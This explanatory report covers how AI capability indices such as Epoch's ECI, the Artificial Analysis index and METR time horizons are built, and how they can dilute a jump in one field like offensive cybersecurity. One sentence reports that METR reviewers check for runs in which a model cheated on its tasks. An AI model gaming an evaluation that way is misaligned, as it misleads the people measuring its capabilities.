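# Single-number AI capability indices and the domain-specific jumps they can miss

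## What a capability index is for, and what counts as a jump

A capability index combines an AI model's results on many tests into one number, so that people can rank models and follow their progress. The tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's results, usually from 0% to 100%. A general index uses benchmarks from as many fields as its makers can cover, while a domain index is limited to one field, such as mathematics or cybersecurity. The general index this report mentions most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares it to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

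### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall in the middle of its range. Models that fail every task all score 0%, and those that complete every task all score 100%, however much they differ in ability. Epoch AI points out that models improve so quickly that their scores do not stay in the middle for long.

Scores on a mathematics benchmark can go from near zero to near the maximum in about a year. In Epoch AI's published scores, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of much harder competition problems. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o still got only 6% on the competition problems, and GPT-5, one year later, got 91%. Someone following only the competition test would have seen little change for about a year and a half, then a steep rise, and the test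 now has little room left to measure further improvement.

The end state is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for it: the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they speak of stagnation, since a new kind of model may yet pull the scores apart. To grade benchmarks they take the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of test items $n$, and compute

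$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

$R$ is the gap between first and fifth place divided by its expected noise. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the top five models score from 95% down to 92%, the noise is about 6 points and $R$ is about 0.5. $S$ is then about 0.79, which is in the paper's "high saturation" band. If fifth place scored 70% instead, $S$ would be under 0.001.

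By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined showed saturation, which was more common in older ones. Having experts write the test questions helped, but keeping the questions private made little difference. The count of 29 deserves some caution because the formula has no term for the maximum score, so five models bunched at 20% can also get a high value. The formula also uses the square root of $n$, rather than the $n$ of ordinary sampling theory, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. With plain $n$, the example above drops from 0.79 to less than 0.001. They tested this choice and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. It is safe to believe that older benchmarks tend to become saturated, but how many have done so depends a good deal on the threshold chosen.

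The practical maximum can also be below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make a correct answer impossible or a matter of luck. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treated 95% as full marks on one cybersecurity benchmark because about 5% of its tasks were described too vaguely to be solved as intended.

### Why people want one number

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so models from different years often have no useful test in common. In Epoch's table of three mathematics benchmarks, Mistral 7B (September 2023) has only a GSM8K score, 54%. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) has no GSM8K score, but it scored 84% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition test, and 10% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The two can still be compared indirectly, through other models that have scores on both GSM8K and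 OTIS Mock AIME. An index combines many such links to put every model on one scale, on which Epoch gave Mistral 7B 112 and o3 144. The link in this example is weak because the models with both scores got between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and no more than 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, and scores near the top or bottom of a test carry little information. This is one reason an index needs dozens of benchmarks of graded difficulty.

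When old and new models share a scale, readers can see the trend over several years and whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI stresses this use most. It hopes for an early warning if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research itself, but concedes in the same text that describing a model's capability by a single number is "over-simplified".

A third use is to set limits. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then proposed that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to serving outside customers and to published safety research. Regulators would adjust those shares according to a measure of capability, perhaps the ECI. Another option in the proposal is to bar companies from using models above a set ECI value for AI research.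 The group expects companies to try to game whatever measure regulators choose. It also suggests that the measure might work better if it focused on risky abilities, which is partly an argument for the domain index.

Single numbers for AI capability come in three main families:

- Combined benchmark scores, such as the ECI, place models and benchmarks on one fitted scale.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.
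- Prediction loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen, and lower is better.

All three put models in a rough order, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none of them measures how much better one model is than another. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that an index point, or a doubling of a time horizon, is the same amount of extra capability everywhere on its scale. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. According to the essay, this equality comes from the curve Epoch chose to fit and not from anything observed. The objection seems right to me in principle, and it matters for anyone who wants to call a gain "large".

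### Measuring a jump in months

One way round the difficulty is to express a gain in time. A domain jump, as the term is used from here on, is a gain in one field well above what that field's earlier trend predicted for the date, and its size is the number of months by which it runs ahead of that trend. The method comes from AI Impacts (2019), a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances. If $y$ is the measure, $t$ the date and $r$ the earlier rate of progress per month, the size of the jump is

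$$J = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Suppose a domain index stands at 109 and has been rising by 1 point a month. Three months later, a new model reaches 118. At the old rate, that 9-point gain would have taken nine months instead of three, so the jump is six months.

The subtraction usefully makes $J$ zero when a field stands still for a year and one release then delivers exactly the year's missing progress. But if a measure has never left zero, $r$ is also zero, and any progress becomes an infinite jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately for that reason. The number of scooters of a given brand, for example, goes from zero to one on the first day of production. A very hard new benchmark that every earlier model failed has the same problem.

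AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Months are a more practical unit for benchmarks that last only one to three years. The group also had a researcher judge whether each case clearly departed from an established trend, since a new point is expected to miss a line drawn through scattered data.

Measuring a jump in months does not fully remove the problem of scale. The result does not depend on the units, but it does depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a time horizon is 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes at six-month intervals, then 320 minutes six months later. If the trend is exponential, the last step is two doublings where the trend predicted one, so the jump is six months. If the trend is linear, rising at the average rate of the earlier points, the same step is a jump of more than four and a half years. The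 exponential trend is clearly the sensible choice here because the earlier points double regularly. Real data are seldom this regular, so a figure in months means little unless its author also states which trend it extends.

### Level, rate and threshold

A single surprising release can fit any of three patterns, which call for different responses. The table shows invented quarterly index values for the first two. In both, the index rises 3 points a quarter until the change in quarter 5.

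| Quarter | Earlier trend, extended | Level rise | Months ahead | Rate rise | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 103 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 0 |
| 3 | 106 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| 4 | 109 | 109 | 0 | 109 | 0 |
| 5 | 112 | 118 | 6 | 115 | 3 |
| 6 | 115 | 121 | 6 | 121 | 6 |
| 7 | 118 | 124 | 6 | 127 | 9 |
| 8 | 121 | 127 | 6 | 133 | 12 |

In a level rise the field moves up once and then goes on at its old pace, so the lead over the earlier trend stays at six months. In a rate rise the pace itself doubles and the lead keeps growing. Statisticians who study the effect of an event on a series of measurements, such as a new law on accident figures, separate the two with one equation, given here in the form used by *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*:

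$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, $T$ is the time of the change, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the rise in level and $\beta_3$ is the rise in rate. If $T$ is quarter 4, the first pattern has $\beta_2 = 6$ and $\beta_3 = 0$, and the second has $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 3$. As *Time series analysis for psychological research* notes, the level and the rate can change at once.

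In quarter 5 nobody can tell which pattern has begun, because one point above the line fits both. Only results from later models can show which it is. AISI was in this position in May 2026, when two new models had beaten its earlier trend for cyber time horizons and AISI wrote that it could not yet say whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The difference matters a great deal to defenders, who can plan around a single loss of six months but not around a lead time that shrinks every quarter.

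In the third pattern, a model's ability rises smoothly and at some point becomes high enough to be useful. AI Impacts compares this to steadily improving boats that will one day reach the next island. Suppose a job takes 30 steps in a row, a failure at any step ruins it, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If the success rate per step over five quarters is 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%, the success rate for the whole job is 4%, 8%, 16%, 29% and 55%. A firm that will use the model only if it finishes the job at least half the time adopts it in the fifth quarter. The jump is zero months when measured per step, but the formula above gives six months for the whole job, measured in percentage points. Both figures correctly describe the same model, so anyone claiming a jump should always state what they measured.

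AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often produce sudden changes in value. It argues that if passing a threshold would bring an outsized reward, people will spend heavily to pass it early, and the cost will offset much of the gain. The group admits that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that somebody sees the threshold and aims for it. When a skill improves as a side effect of general training, it may cross a threshold without anyone having spent money specifically to get it there.

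### The cybersecurity terms

The main case below is offensive cybersecurity, which involves both vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding weaknesses in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to make the software do something its owner has not authorised. Epoch AI distinguishes the two because an attacker needs both, and because a model can improve a lot at one and little at the other.

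A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the model must find and use a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or does not. A cyber range is larger. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a simulated version of an organisation's network, tools and applications in which people can practise safely and legally. Testers want both because, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack strings together dozens of steps across several machines. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, and a model gets credit for the steps it completes even if it doesn't finish. The range has no active defenders,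 so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected network.

The best-known candidate for a domain jump is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, which Epoch AI put about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity. Can a gain like this leave a general index almost unchanged, and if so, which tests and statistics would reveal the gain?

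## Building an index from benchmark scores

When a model gets much better at hacking, whether a general index moves depends largely on choices its makers made before that model existed. The makers choose benchmarks, collect scores, average the scores or fit a curve to them, fix a scale, and ideally report a margin of error. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average, while the ECI is a fitted scale.

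### Choosing benchmarks and collecting scores

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. The ECI included nearly 40 benchmarks when Epoch announced it in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. By September 2026, Epoch's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with ECI values for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from public leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Only two, Cybench and ExploitBench, are specifically about cybersecurity.

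Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are old and saturated, like GSM8K. Epoch keeps them because a wider range of difficulty gives more precise estimates. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and it relies on its own tests and the leaderboards to limit the resulting bias.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, looked for signs of such bias. It estimated models' capabilities once from nine recent benchmarks on which AI companies had publicly reported scores, and once from ten on which none had. The first set gave higher estimates, by about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large (average p-value 0.22), so the test gives no clear evidence of gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, it could easily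 have missed a modest effect.

Raw percentages from different tests are not yet comparable, because guessing earns points on some and faulty questions cost points on others. Epoch therefore rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score counts as 1. If $g$ is the score from guessing and $c$ the attainable maximum, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$s' = \frac{s-g}{c-g}$$

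Rescaling raw benchmark scores sets guessing to 0% and the highest achievable score to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a raw 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the maximum score on those tiers is 57%, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%.

Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch takes the highest to capture the upper end of what a model can do. This probably favours models tested in many settings, since the best of five noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two.

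Finally, Epoch AI leaves out models with too little data. Its *Methodology* sets the minimum at four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. This rule can exclude important models. For example, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* mentions an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that has enough results for a cybersecurity index but no general ECI.

### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine scores is to give each benchmark a weight and add up the weighted results. If $s_i$ is a model's score on evaluation $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight, with all weights adding up to 1, the index is

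$$I = 100 \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Artificial Analysis uses nine evaluations in version 5 of its index. They fall into four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects spanning several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
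| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

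None of the nine benchmarks is devoted to cybersecurity, so a jump in hacking ability could raise the index only through skills that the coding and command-line tasks also require.

Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is 26.05, and the published index value is 26.0. Small differences like this come partly from rounding and partly from AA-Briefcase, which does not produce a percentage.

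Part of AA-Briefcase compares two models' work on the same task and uses the results to calculate an Elo rating, the system used in chess. To turn the rating into a score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, so it scores 25%. A gain of 200 Elo points adds 10 percentage points on this evaluation and 1.5 points on the whole index. A model's rating can change when new models join the comparison, so the company freezes the value it uses in the index when it adds the model.

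Version 5.0 (October 2026) added FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, and replaced CritPt with a harder subset of its second version. The company dropped four older evaluations and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. Going by the published weights, half of the index now comes from tests that were not in version 4.3 a month earlier.

After a change on this scale, new scores cannot be compared with old ones. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had become worse. A revision can also make models appear to have improved more than they did. The best model had 50 points on version 4.0 in January and 60 on version 4.1 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Some of those ten points may be progress, but the company had also replaced two of the tests, removed another and raised the weight of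 its Agents category from 25% to 34%. Measuring how much of a difference comes from the tests requires a model scored on both versions.

Smaller changes to the index also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new set of graders and an updated version of one test, which raised scores slightly without any change in the models. Anyone who quotes a value from this index should therefore give the version number, including the part after the decimal point.

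### Fitting a curve to the scores

Comparing models by their average score requires a score for every model on every test, and historical data are far from complete. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802, so about four-fifths of their table was empty.

Their answer was to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. The score they expect from model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

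$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast the score rises as models improve. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply within a narrow range. A test with questions of mixed difficulty covers a wider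 range, but less precisely.

The equation comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. It lets examiners compare pupils who took different tests. The original method uses answers to individual questions, whereas the ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, because overall scores are the only published results for many benchmarks.

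A small invented case shows how the comparison works. Models A and B share only benchmark Y.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every slope be 0.1 and set the difficulty of Y at 140. Turning the equation round gives

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

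1. A's 27% on Y puts it 10 points below the difficulty of Y, so $C_A = 130$.
2. B's 73% on Y puts it 10 points above, so $C_B = 150$.
3. A's 88% on X means that X is 20 points easier than A is capable, so $D_X = 110$.
4. B's 27% on Z means that Z is 10 points harder than B is capable, so $D_Z = 160$.

Both models and all three benchmarks are now on one scale, which gives predictions for the missing scores. B should get about 98% on X, and A about 5% on Z. The gap between A and B comes entirely from Y, the test they share. The other two tests become useful when more models are added. If model N takes only Z and scores 50%, its capability is 160, which is 30 points above A, although A and N have no test in common.

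Real scores are never this consistent. Suppose N is later tested on Y as well and scores 80%. That score implies a capability of about 154, but the score on Z implied 160. No set of values now matches every score exactly, so the fit finds the values that come closest overall. The ECI originally used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. In the example, with the slopes and the difficulty of Y held fixed, the best fit puts N at about 157, Z at about 157 and B at about 149.

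Epoch's full expression also contained a second sum, the regularisation term. For $M$ models and $B$ benchmarks, the quantity to minimise was

$$\sum_{n}(\text{predicted}_n - \text{observed}_n)^2 + \frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\left(\sum_b(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2) + \sum_m C_m^2\right)$$

The first sum runs over all the scores. The second is a penalty on large values. Without it, a model with 100% on all its tests would have no finite capability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the penalty is divided by 253, which makes it very weak. In the paper's original units, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and the penalty on that value adds about as much to the total as an error of five percentage points in predicting a single score.

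The least-squares sum has one term for each score, regardless of how many questions the benchmark contains. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty therefore doubles its weight without adding any information. For example, if a model scores 38% on one benchmark and 62% on another, both with a difficulty of 145 and equal slopes, the fit estimates its capability at 145. If the second benchmark is split into two halves and the model scores 62% on each, the estimate rises to about 146.6.

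The ECI has separate entries for FrontierMath's easier tiers and its hardest one, for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. The splits aren't arbitrary, since the parts differ in difficulty or content, but each family still contributes more than one term, while MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, contributes one. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit individual questions, so that merely splitting a benchmark would change nothing. Very long benchmarks could then dominate unless the makers of the index set limits on them.

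### Fixing the scale

The equation depends only on the distance between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. This leaves the scale undetermined in two ways. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the distances stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Somebody therefore has to fix a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. When they tried other benchmarks in that role, the estimates changed only slightly. For the public index, Epoch uses two models as anchors: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Every other value follows from

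$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. By these figures, one of the paper's units is worth about 24 points on the public ECI scale, and o3 is at about 147.

An ECI value means nothing in isolation. A model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130, because the zero point is arbitrary, and Epoch has published no value that stands for human ability. Differences do have a meaning, which a reader can express in at least three ways:

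- In expected scores, one ECI point is worth about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML for a model near their level of difficulty. It is worth almost nothing on a test that the model finds far too easy or too hard.
- In time, one point is about 26 days of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer).
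- In task length, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI was launched.

The founding paper also supports Lewis's (2026) objection in *General capability* that ECI points need not be equal units of capability. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well ($R^2$ was 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% if the straight line is used, but twice the gain if the S-curve is used. Overlapping benchmarks reduce this disagreement, since a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle range of another. But the data do not show which curve is right, and the size of a point depends partly on that choice.

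Intuition is a weak check on an index. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in the paper's longer data set the later step was larger, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable. They also warn that the estimates for the oldest models are based on sparse data.

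A model's published value can change even when nobody has tested it again. In the worked example, B fell from 150 to about 149 because a new score for N made benchmark Z look easier, so B's poor result on Z counted against it more. Very hard new benchmarks will probably cause similar changes. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, since most models still score near zero on them. When better models arrive, the difficulty estimates may fall, which would change other values too.

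The anchors hide some of this movement. If B were an anchor, its value would stay at 150 by definition, and the other values would adjust instead. The upper anchor has also changed slightly. At launch it was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but Epoch now combines a model's best scores across settings. This may partly explain why o3 is listed at 144 in one of Epoch's tables and 147 in another.

Nobody should therefore add a new ECI value to an old table. The *Changelog* (2026) for NCRI, another fitted index, makes this a formal rule. It distinguishes relabelling the scale, where a simple formula converts old values to new, from refitting the index, after which no conversion exists and each model needs a new estimate. For the ECI, the safe course is to download the whole series again and record the date.

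### Reporting uncertainty

Benchmark scores are noisy, so each value would be uncertain even if the curve were chosen perfectly. An error of the same size matters more when the score is near 100% than when it is near 50%. With a slope of 0.1, raising a score from 50% to 52% adds less than one point to a model's estimated capability, but raising it from 95% to 97% adds more than five.

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every model. The new fit starts from very loose assumptions, called priors, about capabilities, difficulties and slopes. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, with sets that better match the scores and the priors appearing more often. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5%.

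The new fit also has an explicit description of the noise. If $\mu$ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the actual score is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark $b$ at an expected score of 50%. Epoch estimates it separately for each benchmark. If $\sigma_b$ is 10 percentage points, the typical deviation is 10 points in the middle of the range but only 4.4 at an expected score of 95%. Least squares treats a five-point miss the same way in both places. The Bayesian fit treats it as ordinary noise in the first case and as somewhat surprising in the second.

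Epoch rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two anchors therefore have no interval, even though their capability isn't known precisely. The intervals for other models describe their positions relative to these two.

In Epoch's table, o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap alone does not make the ranking doubtful, because both scores come from the same draws and can rise or fall together. The share of draws in which o3 scores higher is a better statistic for judging the ranking, and the maker of a Bayesian index can calculate it with very little extra computation.

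The intervals don't include uncertainty about the equation or the choice of benchmarks. To see how much this choice matters, Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times with random benchmarks left out. The estimated rate of progress was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54, so the general trend is fairly robust to the choice of tests. But the experiment only removed tests from an existing collection, so it provides little evidence about skills that the collection hardly covers, such as cybersecurity.

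### Choosing between an average and a fit

A weighted average is easier to check because its weights are public and a reader can recompute a model's value from its category scores. Splitting a benchmark with a 10% weight into two halves doesn't distort the index, since each half can get 5%. However, the makers must run every test on every model they list, and when they replace a saturated test, the new values aren't comparable with the old ones. An average suits a buyer who wants to compare the models currently on sale.

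For trends over several years, a fitted index is better and perhaps the only workable choice, because nobody is going to run today's hardest tests on every model since 2023. Its users have to assume a particular curve and a single ability behind all the scores, and accept index values that change. They can test some of these assumptions with the public code linked from Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The effect of a sudden gain is also easier to predict for the Artificial Analysis index than for the ECI. If a new model gains 20 percentage points on FrontierCode and nothing else changes, the Artificial Analysis index rises by 3 points. The same gain has no fixed effect on the ECI, because the effect depends on the benchmark's slope, how close the model's capability is to the benchmark's difficulty, and which other tests the model has taken.

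## Using task length or prediction loss as the single number

A time horizon and log-perplexity (a measure of prediction loss) each give one number per model without combining dozens of benchmarks, but either can miss a sharp gain in one field.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the time horizon well known and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. METR then runs each model six independent times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

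Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

This is the same function the ECI uses, with $\log_2 h$ in place of capability and $\log_2 t$ in place of difficulty. The ECI's difficulty values come from the models' own scores, whereas METR's come from how long humans take to do the tasks. A time horizon therefore needs no anchor models and is measured in hours.

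Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6. The curve gives it a 92% chance on a 15-minute task, 77% on a one-hour task and 35% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta} \approx 48 \text{ minutes}$$

This model's horizon is four hours or 48 minutes depending on the success rate, so a horizon quoted without that rate means little. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

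A model's success can be uneven even on tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of short software exercises. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

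Because the suite mixes fields, its combined score can dilute a jump in one of them. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are in cybersecurity, the model above starts with a two-hour horizon in every field, and its cybersecurity horizon then grows eightfold to 16 hours. If nothing else changes and task lengths are similar across fields, the combined 50% point rises only to a little under three hours. Someone who saw only the combined figure would mistake the eightfold gain in cybersecurity for a modest gain in every field.

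### Equal doublings may not be equal gains

Each doubling of the task length an AI can handle may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

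A flat stretch like this can produce a false jump. Suppose, as a simplification, that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are equally hard for AI, and that a model family improves at a constant pace that normally doubles its horizon every quarter. Once its horizon reaches 2 minutes, it soon rises to 30, nearly four doublings. If this happens within one quarter, the formula for a jump gives almost nine months, even though the underlying ability has improved at its usual pace. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

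Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of its peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. The first objection affects the estimated horizons more than their trend. If METR's testers were twice as fast as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the testers' speed advantage varied with task length.

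METR largely accepts the point about realism. Its tasks are tidier than paid work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours, since an experienced employee who knows the project might need less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks from real work rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which means it doubled every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success came to depend less on task length. Both calculations extend a curve beyond two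 data points, and the 80% result extends it so far that it is only a hint.

The hint is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. On its own tasks, METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If the two trends differ on real work, a single horizon hides the change in reliability.

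A single task length also doesn't show how performance varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, they have little data near the point where the curve crosses 50%.

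Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and the slope is fixed at 0.6. Based on these ten tasks alone, a model that completes six has a horizon of about 26 hours. A model that completes seven has a horizon of about 43 hours, or about 70 if the slope is 0.4 instead. One lucky run or one faulty task can therefore change the estimate more than months of real progress.

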